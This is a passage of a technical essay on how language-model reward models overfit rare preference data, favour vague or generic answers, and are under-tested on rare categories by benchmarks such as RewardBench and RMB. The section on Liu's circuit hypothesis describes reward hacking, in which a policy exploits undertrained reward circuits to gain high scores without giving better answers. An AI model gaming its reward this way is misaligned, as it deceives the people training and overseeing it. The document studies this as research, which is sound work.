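Zhu and colleagues' first experiment used tables of 10 and 20 options with 60 comparisons, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. A pair compared once has a rate of 0.01/60 ≈ 0.00017, well below β, while a pair that dominates the data has a rate close to 0.01, well above it. The loss over all pairs eventually rose under ordinary training, and it also rose under a pessimistic method that subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score. Under Iterative Data Smoothing, the loss fell until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues ran only one random seed.

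For their language-model experiments, Zhu and colleagues took prompts and answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data but replaced the human labels. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to assign "true" rewards, then generated labels from those rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using α = 10⁻⁵, β = 0.7 and batches of 128. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling until convergence. When they trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the ordinary reward models, its true reward began to decline within a few thousand steps, but with the smoothed reward models it kept rising. On a second data set, made up of summaries, the reward models' accuracies were closer together but the policies still differed clearly.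 They present these results as curves, without a table of scores.

The experiments are good evidence that smoothing reduces overfitting but weak evidence that rare comparisons cause overfitting, because Zhu and colleagues did not break down the results by how common each prompt or category was. In most preference data, annotators also compare each pair of answers only once, so the argument about rates could apply only to patterns that many pairs share, and the tabular analysis doesn't cover those patterns.

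Reward models also overfit in practice. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, which the company attributes to memorisation. Cohere trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones, using soft labels in both stages. Gold-standard comparisons had a label of 0.999, or 0.5 for ties. With a label of 0.999, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log 999 ≈ 6.9 points, so the best estimate of the difference is finite even when no other comparison in the data bears on it. Label smoothing is a related technique that softens every label by a fixed amount. *GRAM* (2025) shows that its version amounts to adding a regularisation term to the Bradley–Terry loss. Fixed smoothing prevents infinite estimates but, unlike Zhu's method, doesn't distinguish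 rare comparisons from common ones.

### What a pretrained reward model already knows

In a table of scores, learning about options 1 and 2 provides no information about option 3. A real reward model, however, starts as a language model already trained on text that includes shell scripts and Polish conversation, and its scores depend on features that occur in answers to many prompts.

*SparseRM* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The paper selected the ten features most useful for telling truthful answers from false ones. One responds to wrong or untrue remarks, and another to negation or disagreement. If the untruth feature also responds to untrue remarks in Polish, a reward model that learns to penalise it from English comparisons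 will mark down false claims in Polish even if it has seen no Polish comparisons.

This kind of sharing determines how much a reward model must learn from the roughly 89 Bash comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. If Bash preferences depended on ten unrelated questions, each with about nine comparisons and a one-point reward gap, the majority vote on each question would be wrong about 6.5% of the time. If the pretrained features already settle eight of those questions, the other two can have more than forty comparisons each.

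Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's judgement of a comparison depends on having trained on it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters separately on 25 subsets of each of two data sets, PRISM (57,900 comparisons) and Community (137,000). Each comparison was in 20 of the 25 subsets. For each comparison, they took the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the human's choice, then subtracted the average for the models not trained on it. They kept each user's comparisons together, so an unseen comparison always came from an unseen user.

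The models predicted most comparisons well without having trained on them, whereas a table of scores would give an unseen pair a probability near 0.5. Few comparisons depended heavily on memorisation. Training also improved predictions most on comparisons where people strongly preferred one answer, even though close calls had more room for improvement. In PRISM, this might partly reflect the training loss, which accounted for the strength of preference, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the loss did not.

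In Community, the models did much worse on comparisons from one group, users with at most a secondary education, when they had trained only on other people's comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost all of its members came from a second round of recruitment. The researchers did not sort comparisons by how common their category was, so the study doesn't show how well pretrained knowledge covers rare kinds of prompt.

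### When a rare case must be learned individually

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, works out when a model needs to memorise single examples. He counts a label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on it but would be unlikely to predict it otherwise. Verhoeven's measure adapts this definition to comparisons.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, some of which appear only once among n training examples. Ignoring such an example reduces accuracy if the rest of the data don't reveal its label, the label is more likely to be right than wrong, and the subpopulation is common enough to matter later, with a frequency of around 1/n. A single example isn't enough to determine whether its subpopulation is that common or so rare that it will almost never appear again. A learner therefore has to memorise the useless examples to avoid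 missing the useful ones. If no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring single examples barely reduces accuracy.

Feldman calculates the error for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are two possible labels and one subpopulation's label can't be inferred from another's, the lowest achievable error is 8.5%. A learner that guesses on the subpopulations it has seen only once has an error of about 12.5%.

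Preference labels are noisier than this. In Feldman's theory, the penalty for ignoring a label is multiplied by the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If labels are right 73% of the time, as in the three-option example, that factor is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and the 4-point penalty falls to about 1.8 points. For the Arena votes on bare greetings, which Jung's team judged mostly arbitrary, the factor is close to zero, so memorising them has almost no benefit.

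Feldman's result seems to conflict with Iterative Data Smoothing, which deliberately lets rare labels fade, because Feldman counts wrong predictions while Zhu's theorem concerns the training loss, which also penalises overconfidence. Suppose two answers differ by one point of true reward and, before any labels, either is equally likely to be the better one. The first annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time, so following that label is much better than tossing a coin. A second annotator agrees with the first with probability 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.607, so the score difference that minimises the expected loss is log(0.607/0.393) ≈ 0.43 points. The expected loss is then 0.67, compared with 0.69 if the model ignores the label and 1.23 if it separates the answers by three points. A reward model should therefore shift its scores slightly towards a lone label. Training to convergence shifts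 them too far, and smoothing that returns them to equality discards useful information.

Experiments on image classifiers partially support the theory. Feldman reports that in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that removing the examples that most needed memorising did less harm than removing an equal share of those that needed it least. Both findings can hold because rare examples can be useful even though common ones contribute more in total.

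Mislabelled examples and valuable rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical data sets. Both cautions matter more for preference data, where one label in four may favour the worse answer, than for the image benchmarks Feldman had in mind.

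### The hypothesis of undertrained circuits

In the position paper *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) proposes that scarcity error comes from a reward model's circuits, which are groups of components in a neural network that together perform some function. Liu had earlier reported that language models handle rare words with scattered groups of neurons that respond mainly to those words. Liu hypothesises that reward models likewise develop circuits for rare kinds of preference, and that these circuits get too little training and give overconfident, inconsistent scores. A policy could then learn to produce answers that exploit these circuits. Liu considers this the root of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers.

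Liu writes the reward as a weighted sum of circuit activations plus a remainder, and calls a circuit specialised for the tail if its average activation is higher on rare inputs than on common ones by more than a threshold. The paper then states a bound on the loss for rare inputs:

L_tail ≤ L_head + C √(|C_tail| log(1/δ)) / √N_tail + β · Div(C_tail, C_head).

Here |C_tail| is the number of tail circuits, N_tail is the number of rare training examples, and Div is a "divergence" between tail and head circuits. C is a constant, and δ is presumably the probability that the bound fails.

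The paper says the bound can be derived but doesn't give the derivation, list the assumptions required, define Div or explain β. The second term has a familiar form, since statistical errors often shrink with the square root of the number of examples. But it counts circuits without regard to their size, so two very small circuits would count for more than one very large one.

As written, the bound also seems to fail for the earlier reward model with a single weight for bulleted lists. The second term is zero because that model has no tail circuits, which also leaves none for Div to compare. The bound would then put the tail loss at or below the head loss, but the tail loss is 0.98 and the head loss is 0.61. Liu also concludes from the bound that greater divergence between the circuits worsens errors on rare inputs. An upper bound can't establish this, and the model with two separate weights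 did better in the tail because it treated the categories differently.

Liu proposes finding the tail circuits, assessing how easily a policy could exploit them, and strengthening the weakest with extra data, regularisation and model ensembles. One of the criteria is contradictory, because Liu describes highly consistent circuits as exploitable but the vulnerability formula gives them lower scores. Several of the proposed losses also require a target reward for each input, which comparisons don't provide. Liu reports no experiments.

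No later study appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It examined two reward models with 8 billion parameters, each on about 695 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test set. Nadaf measured how much each component added to the score, then replaced the component's activity on one answer with its activity on the other and recorded how the score changed. The two measures ranked the components differently, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. A sum like Liu's can therefore be correct without showing which components matter, although Liu's plan includes such a replacement test as a check. Nadaf grouped the comparisons by helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, not by rarity, so it remains unknown whether reward models have separate circuits for rare inputs.

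## Whether skewed data makes reward models favour generic answers

In rare categories, where a reward model has learned little about what people want, it might score answers by qualities that win comparisons in almost every category, such as fluent prose, tidy formatting and broad coverage. If so, it would overrate generic answers in those rare categories.

Suppose someone asks how to stop a scheduled Bash script from starting while its previous run is still active. A specialist might explain in two plain sentences that running the script through `flock -n` with a lock file makes a second copy exit at once. A generic answer would be a neatly formatted overview of good practice for scheduled tasks, with bullet points on logging, monitoring and testing, which would be accurate but wouldn't solve the problem.

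### Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

A generic answer suits many prompts, so changing the prompt should barely affect its score. The same change should sharply lower the specialist answer's score, because that answer is useless for almost any other question. The table gives invented scores for both answers when paired with the Bash question and with a question about running weekly team meetings.

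| Prompt | Specialist answer | Generic answer | Specialist minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash script | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Team meetings | −0.8 | 1.1 | −1.9 |

This reward model uses the prompt, since the specialist answer loses 1.8 points when paired with the wrong question and the generic answer loses only 0.3. It still scores the generic answer higher for the Bash question. A test for generic preference therefore has to measure both how much the gap between the two scores changes with the prompt and which answer scores higher with the right prompt.

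The fall in a single answer's score can mislead because it includes any offset between the two prompts' scores. That offset doesn't affect the gap between the two answers' scores, which changes by 1.5 points here.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, designed a test of this kind. They rescore each answer under its own prompt, a fixed generic instruction, several wrong prompts and three paraphrases of its prompt. The paraphrases show how much the wording alone affects the score. Their wrong-prompt measure is the fall in a single answer's score, so it includes the offset. They also found that offsets contain useful information. Subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of answers kept every ranking within a prompt the same, but it made the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale, for all six of their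 main reward models.

A reward model is sometimes correct to give the same response nearly the same score across different prompts. For example, a short refusal suits thousands of harmful requests and may be the best answer to each.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward into two parts:

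r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

The prompt-free reward, r₂, depends only on the answer. The prompt-related reward, r₁, depends on the answer and the prompt together. Many splits satisfy this equation, so Mao and colleagues add a requirement: without the prompt-free part, the reward model should have no overall preference between two answers until it knows the prompt. If Δr(x) is the gap between the two answers' scores under prompt x, the prompt-free gap is the number d that solves

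average over x of σ(Δr(x) − d) = 1/2.

The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced these two answers. The left side falls as d rises, so a binary search finds d without training a second model. If the two prompts in the table have equal weight, d is −1.15, which means the generic answer has a prompt-free lead of 1.15 points. The specialist answer's fit to the Bash question offsets only 0.75 points of that lead.

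The rule comes from conditions on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The prompt-related preference must share no information with what the reward model prefers without the prompt, and the prompt-free preference must contain no information from the prompt. Among the splits that meet both conditions, Mao and colleagues choose the one whose prompt-related preference is most uncertain.

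Averaging each answer's score over prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could dominate the result. Suppose answer A scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while answer B scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is about 1, although B scores higher on 999 of every 1,000 prompts. Mao's rule instead gives B a prompt-free lead of about one point.

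The weights can make the prompt-free gap misleading. An answer about flock and lock files is very unlikely to have come from a question about meetings, so an exact calculation would put nearly all the weight on the Bash question. The prompt-free gap would then nearly equal the whole gap, even if the reward model's preference depended entirely on the prompt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt-free reward follows the total reward closely when an answer's plausible prompts vary little. They also warn that a sum of two parts may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

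They use the split to choose training examples instead. For each batch, they sort the comparisons into two clusters by the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected answers, then train on the cluster with smaller values. The other comparisons return to the pool and can be tried again a limited number of times. A comparison with a large positive gap is already ranked correctly for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so training on it could strengthen the bias.

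On 300,000 public comparisons, this method raised a Llama 3 reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 72% to 82%, and a Mistral model's from 66% to 75%. Mao and colleagues also trained reward models on a smaller data set and used each to select the best of 32 answers. The selected answers' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. Reducing prompt-free preferences seems to help, but none of these results compares common categories with rare ones.

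### From common categories to a generic preference

The case for blaming skewed data rests on four claims:

1. Common categories have most of the weight in the training loss.
2. Some features of answers, such as formatting or breadth, win comparisons across those categories.
3. The reward model learns to reward these features with little regard to the prompt.
4. In rare categories, they outweigh the specific content that people want.

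Common categories carry more weight because of the form of the loss, but this changes the result only if the reward model doesn't learn each category separately. A small calculation shows how that could favour generic answers. Suppose that in every comparison one answer is better polished and one has the specific content its category needs, with each trait assigned independently. If the same answer has both traits, it wins 90% of the time. If each answer has one, as with the Bash question, the answer with the specific content wins 70% of the time. Fitting these preferences gives about 0.67 points for polish and 1.52 for content, so a fully trained reward model ranks the specialist answer first.

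Suppose a reward model has one weight for polish, which looks the same in every category, and a separate content weight for each category, because the content people need differs. At the start of training, the gradient on the polish weight is 0.10, and the gradient on a category's content weight is 0.30 times that category's share of the data. A category with a 40% share gets 0.12, so its content weight grows faster than the polish weight from the start. A category with a 1% share gets 0.003, so the polish weight initially grows 33 times as fast as the content weight. The reward model then prefers generic answers in that category until long after the common categories have settled.

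Dividing the data among many categories that require different content is enough to give shared features an advantage, even without skew. With twenty equal categories, each content weight has a gradient of 0.015, and the weight on polish still grows about seven times as fast. Skew removes that advantage in the largest categories and increases it in the smallest.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model has to learn separately what makes content good in each category. If a pretrained feature already responds to whether an answer solves the problem in the prompt, the reward model could learn from common categories to reward that feature, and the overview of scheduled tasks would score below an answer that solves the problem. And if annotators in the common categories disliked polished overviews, skewed data would teach the reward model to penalise them in rare categories too.

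So the argument depends on which features win in practice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of the Skywork reward models, a widely used open family. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. These figures support the claim for formatting and, weakly, for jargon. But they pool all the prompts, so they don't show whether lists win in most of the common categories or mainly in a few.

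### How much reward models depend on the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on two of the data sets its developers had trained it on. They replaced each prompt with random ones and recalculated the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The gaps still centred on their original values.

That result is striking but hard to interpret. When the prompt is changed to a question about meetings, two answers about Bash are both useless, and a reward model might reasonably still score the better-written one higher. Changing the prompt is more informative if it reverses which answer is right.

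In another experiment, Mao and colleagues made the right answer depend on the end of the prompt. They took comparisons from a public data set and added copies in which the prompt also asked for an answer as long or as short as possible, whichever made the originally rejected answer the right one. A reward model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the mixture in the ordinary way, learned a strong preference for the originally rejected answers independent of the prompt. Its RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained only on the original comparisons, with most of the drop in reasoning. Their selective method raised accuracy on the mixture to 51.6%. Ordinary training can therefore fail to teach a model to use a decisive instruction in the prompt, at least in a small model.

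*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on pairs of similar prompts with different right answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the other for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Reward models with 7 billion parameters picked the right answer to a given prompt 53.6% of the time, on average across four tasks, compared with about 83% for people. Given one answer and both prompts, the models scored the answer higher under the right prompt 49.4% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence against the models, because the reward offset between prompts can determine which score is higher.

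Evidence from mathematics is mixed. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question had little effect on how well reward models picked the best of several solutions. Perhaps a worked solution reveals enough of the question for a reward model to judge the solution without seeing the question. The models weren't ignoring the question, though, because shuffling the questions so that they no longer matched the solutions did the most harm.

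RMGAP, a benchmark by Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, covers more reward models and more kinds of prompt. It has 1,097 test items, each built in four steps:

1. Take a prompt from an existing test of chat, writing, reasoning or safety.
2. Have language models write four answers that differ widely in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. Show a language model all four answers and have it write, for each one, a new prompt that only that answer suits.
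4. Add two paraphrases of each new prompt.

One item starts from a request to define armed robbery. It pairs a terse, formal answer with a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy answer with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Two language models reviewed the items, and a third settled disagreements. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code for correctness and inspected a random fifth of the items by hand.

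Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for three, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% when choosing among all four answers. The table gives percentages for two dedicated reward models and one general-purpose language model (Qwen2.5-7B) used as a judge.

| Model and measure | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
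| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, pairs | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, best of four | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, pairs | 70.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, best of four | 50.0 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, pairs | 65.1 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, best of four | 42.7 | 38.3 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 39.3 |

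The Skywork model had the highest accuracy on pairs among the 24 configurations tested. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model that ranked the answers in a single response, scored highest at picking from all four answers, with 49.3%. But it gave the same ranking under all three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Consistency has to be considered together with accuracy, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

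The best current models therefore do use the prompt, though they often misjudge which answer fits it. Their mistakes don't necessarily show a preference for generic answers, since all four answers respond to the same original question and none is an all-purpose overview like the one about scheduled tasks. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that chooses the long, formal answer every time it is wrong, which would suggest a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, from one that chooses a different style each time. The main results also have no human score for comparison, so some of the shortfall may come from prompts that don't clearly favour one answer.

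The domain scores don't show an effect of rarity either. The dedicated reward models score highest on chat and safety and lowest on reasoning, but Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning scores are lower because derivations and code explanations leave less room for style. The domains also don't correspond to head and tail categories, because the models they tested have different training mixes.

### Vague answers to specialist questions

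The closest match to the Bash example is a test by Bharadwaj and colleagues that compares vague answers with specific ones. The vague answer mentions many aspects of the topic in general terms, while the specific one is about as long but explains the most relevant aspect in depth. They used 78 human-written questions about language-technology research and 22 generated ones. Three of the researchers judged each pair because the questions needed expertise.

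Similar tests covered length, list formatting, jargon and flattery, with 100 questions for each feature and three paid annotators per pair of answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps side effects of rewriting from affecting only one version.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data. The first two columns below show how often the reward models and people each preferred the version with more of the feature. The last two show the changes, in percentage points, after extra training against that feature. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which a reward model's choice differed from the human majority.

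| Feature | Reward models | People | Change in reward models' rate | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List formatting | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Flattery | slightly below people | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Before the extra training, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs across all five features. They disagreed on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs, and did worse than chance on vagueness. They agreed with people most often about lists, so a strong preference for a feature is not necessarily a bias.

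Three general-purpose language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did. Their judgements differed most from people's on vagueness and length. They chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen in the controlled pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. On average, then, people slightly avoided the features that the models favoured. This difference in direction matters more than the difference in size, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences. Lists and jargon correlated positively with the labels in the training data, so the reward models could have learned and exaggerated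 a real pattern. For vagueness, the correlation in the training data was about the same as in the controlled pairs, where people favoured vague answers much less than the models did, so copying the labels doesn't explain the models' preference for vague answers.

Vague answers may benefit from another feature that the labels do favour, such as structured formatting. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific answer is continuous prose. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time in the formatting test, so formatting could account for part of the vagueness result, even though the answers were matched for length.

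The experiment is good evidence that reward models can overrate broad answers to specialist questions, but much weaker evidence that they do so because such questions are rare. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't count how often research questions occur in the Skywork data, and they didn't repeat the vagueness test on common prompts. The vague answers they tested also stay on topic, so they are less generic than an answer that would suit many different questions.

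The extra training started with comparisons in which neither answer was vague. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to make it vague, and the reward models trained on 1,000 of the resulting pairs. The drop in disagreement has a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 36 points, and average RewardBench accuracy barely changed. Adding comparisons with vague, rejected answers can correct much of the preference for vague answers without rebalancing categories. However, the reward model may still ignore the prompt and now penalise vagueness regardless, which would be wrong when someone asks for a broad overview.

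### Explanations that don't need skewed categories

A reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut for judging quality even if nobody values length itself. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer detailed and comprehensive answers, which also tend to be longer.

Mao and colleagues built a data set in which the longer answer won 80% of the comparisons. With ordinary training, a reward model quickly learned to prefer longer answers regardless of the prompt, and the prompt-free gap shifted towards the longer answer even in pairs where the shorter one should have won. Their selective method kept this preference small and raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. The experiment tested a skew in answer length rather than in category shares.

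Preference data may also do little to train reward models to check whether an answer fits the prompt, since both answers in a comparison usually respond to the same request. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer, and treated a smaller reconstruction error as a better fit. The preferred answer fit better than a stylistic rewrite of it up to 87.7% of the time, but better than the rejected answer only about 50% of the time. By this measure, fit to the prompt is almost useless for predicting which answer people chose. However, the measure is coarse, and both answers to the Bash question might score well on it because both discuss scheduled scripts.

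Lu and colleagues then added the difference in reconstruction error to the Bradley–Terry loss to teach the reward model to give lower scores to answers that fit the prompt poorly. They switch the term off when the preferred answer fits much worse than the rejected one, because a proper refusal can look off-topic. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. They attribute the gain partly to preferred answers usually reflecting the prompt's intent better, which is hard to reconcile with the decoder's 50% result.

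Annotators' preference for familiar text may also matter. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes this preference, called typicality bias, mainly to explain why language models lose variety during policy training. Familiar text can be specific. For example, "Paris" is the most predictable answer to a question about France's capital, but it suits few other questions. The bias would favour a generic answer when the specific content looks unfamiliar, as a lock file might to an annotator who doesn't write scripts. It would also affect balanced data.

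These explanations can combine with skew. Annotators' habits or imbalances within pairs could make polished answers win comparisons in common categories, and skewed data could then lead the reward model to apply the same preference in rare ones. None of the studies above varied only the category shares and measured how much the reward model depended on the prompt, so how much skew contributes is unknown.

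Researchers could test whether skew adds to the problem by training reward models on a fixed set of Bash comparisons plus increasing numbers of general questions on which annotators favour polished answers. At each ratio, they would score specialist and generic answers paired with the Bash prompts and with other prompts. The preference for generic answers should be similar at every ratio if it comes only from scarce Bash data or annotators' tastes. If skew adds to it, the generic answers' lead under the Bash prompts should grow as the number of general questions increases.

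## Why rare categories are poorly tested

"Under-evaluated" can mean that reward models misjudge answers in rare categories, or that researchers have too few test items to tell whether they do. A test item is a comparison kept out of training, and a reward model passes it by scoring the preferred answer higher. Having too few test items can hide a real failure on Bash questions or make a sound reward model look faulty.

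### What an average hides

Suppose Bash questions make up 1% of a test set. If a reward model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, no better than chance, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. An accuracy gain of less than half a point in a category with 70% of the items would offset that drop.

The table gives invented results for two reward models on 5,000 test items.

| | Items | Model A | Model B |
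|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 3,500 | 82% | 84% |
| Python | 1,000 | 80% | 82% |
| Tax law | 250 | 80% | 78% |
| Polish conversation | 200 | 80% | 70% |
| Bash | 50 | 80% | 50% |
| Average over items | | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Average over categories | | 80.4% | 72.8% |
| Worst category | | 80% | 50% |

Model B wins by one point if every item counts equally and loses by almost eight points if every category does. The average over items predicts accuracy in use if users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. The average over categories gives Bash a fifth of the weight, which may be far too much, and it depends on how researchers draw the categories. Splitting Python into ten categories, one per library, with the same accuracy in each would raise model B's average from 72.8% to 78.7%.

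Weighting categories equally also makes the result less precise. Model A's 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points for its average over items and 2.7 for its average over categories. The 50 Bash items contribute two-thirds of the variance in the category average.

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report an average that hides large differences between subsets. The reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2% overall on the Chat Hard section, but 91.9% on one subset and 31.3% on another.

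### How many test items a category needs

If a reward model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n independent items has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n). At 80% accuracy, the margin is about 11 points with 50 items and 2.5 points with 1,000. Researchers need about 290 items per category to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% accuracy in one category and 70% in another at the usual 5% significance level.

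A test set that matches actual use would need 29,000 items to include 290 from a category with a 1% share. Collecting a fixed number from each category requires fewer items, but rare categories may not contain enough. Holding out a tenth of the roughly 89 Bash comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference would give nine test items, each of which would change measured accuracy by 11 points. Holding out more would leave fewer for training.

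Comparing two reward models within a category takes fewer items, because both models can judge the same items. If only the first model is right on 15% of items and only the second is right on 5%, about 155 items are enough to detect the ten-point difference in accuracy.

When a test set has many small categories, the lowest category score is usually low by chance. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 categories, and each category has 50 items. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 69%, and at least one category will score 70% or lower about 71% of the time. With 1,000 items per category, the lowest would average nearly 78%. Adding categories or testing fewer items in each therefore tends to lower the worst-category score, even if the reward model stays the same.

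Researchers can allow for this by widening each category's margin from 11 points to about 17, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 20 categories below 5%. They could instead use half the items to find the worst category and the other half to measure its accuracy, but with only 25 items the margin would be about 16 points. Testing the suspect category on new items would give a clearer answer, if they are available.

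### What the benchmarks cover

RewardBench (Lambert et al.) has 2,985 core items in 23 subsets, grouped into four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Items count equally within a section, except that maths and code each make up half of Reasoning. The overall score is a weighted average of these four sections and a fifth, drawn from older preference test sets, which has half the weight of each of the others. Each of the six programming languages has 164 items and about 1.9% of the overall weight, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% on Rust would lower the overall score by less than 0.6 points.

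Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has fewer items but larger subsets. Its 1,865 items cover six domains: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties (questions with several right answers). In every domain except ties, the reward model has to pick one right answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. The overall score weights the domains equally, so the 102 ties items together count as much as the 495 focus items.

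*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides real users' prompts more finely, into 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. Its overall score gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, averaging accuracy on pairs and accuracy at picking the best of several answers for each. A harmlessness scenario therefore counts about three times as much as a helpfulness scenario, on average.

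| Benchmark | Source | Test items | Subsets | Items per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, core sections | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 | 23 | 28 to 447 |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 | 6 | 102 to 495 |
| RMB | Zhou and colleagues | over 18,000 pairs | 49 | about 370 pairs on average |

Only one of RewardBench's core subsets and three of RewardBench 2's domains have the 290 items needed to detect a ten-point difference reliably. RMB has 370 pairs per scenario, but they come from only about 65 prompts per scenario, or 3,200 in total. A reward model that misinterprets a prompt may get several of its pairs wrong, so those pairs provide less information than the same number from separate prompts. If the correlation between results on the same prompt were 0.3, the 370 pairs would provide as much information as about 150 independent ones, and the margin of error at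 80% accuracy would rise from 4 points to more than 6.

These subsets are also mostly broad domains, and RMGAP's four domains are just as broad. Many kinds of request in the tail have no subset. RewardBench covers C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust but not Bash, and RewardBench 2 has no coding domain. Neither has a subset for Polish or any other language besides English, and Zhou and colleagues kept only English prompts.

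Later benchmarks can have the same gaps. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench reuse RewardBench's prompts and vary the style, surface wording or language. Translating a prompt tests reward models in a new language, but it does not add topics that only speakers of that language ask about.

Malik's team took about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, which gives a better picture of real requests. It then cut about 3,000 candidate prompts to 1,865. For factuality, it dropped the items, roughly 30%, where two language models disagreed about which answer was accurate. For safety, it left out four kinds of request where developers disagree about the right behaviour, including subjective and underspecified questions. Filtering makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it can remove rare prompts because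 the language models that check them have too little information about the subject.

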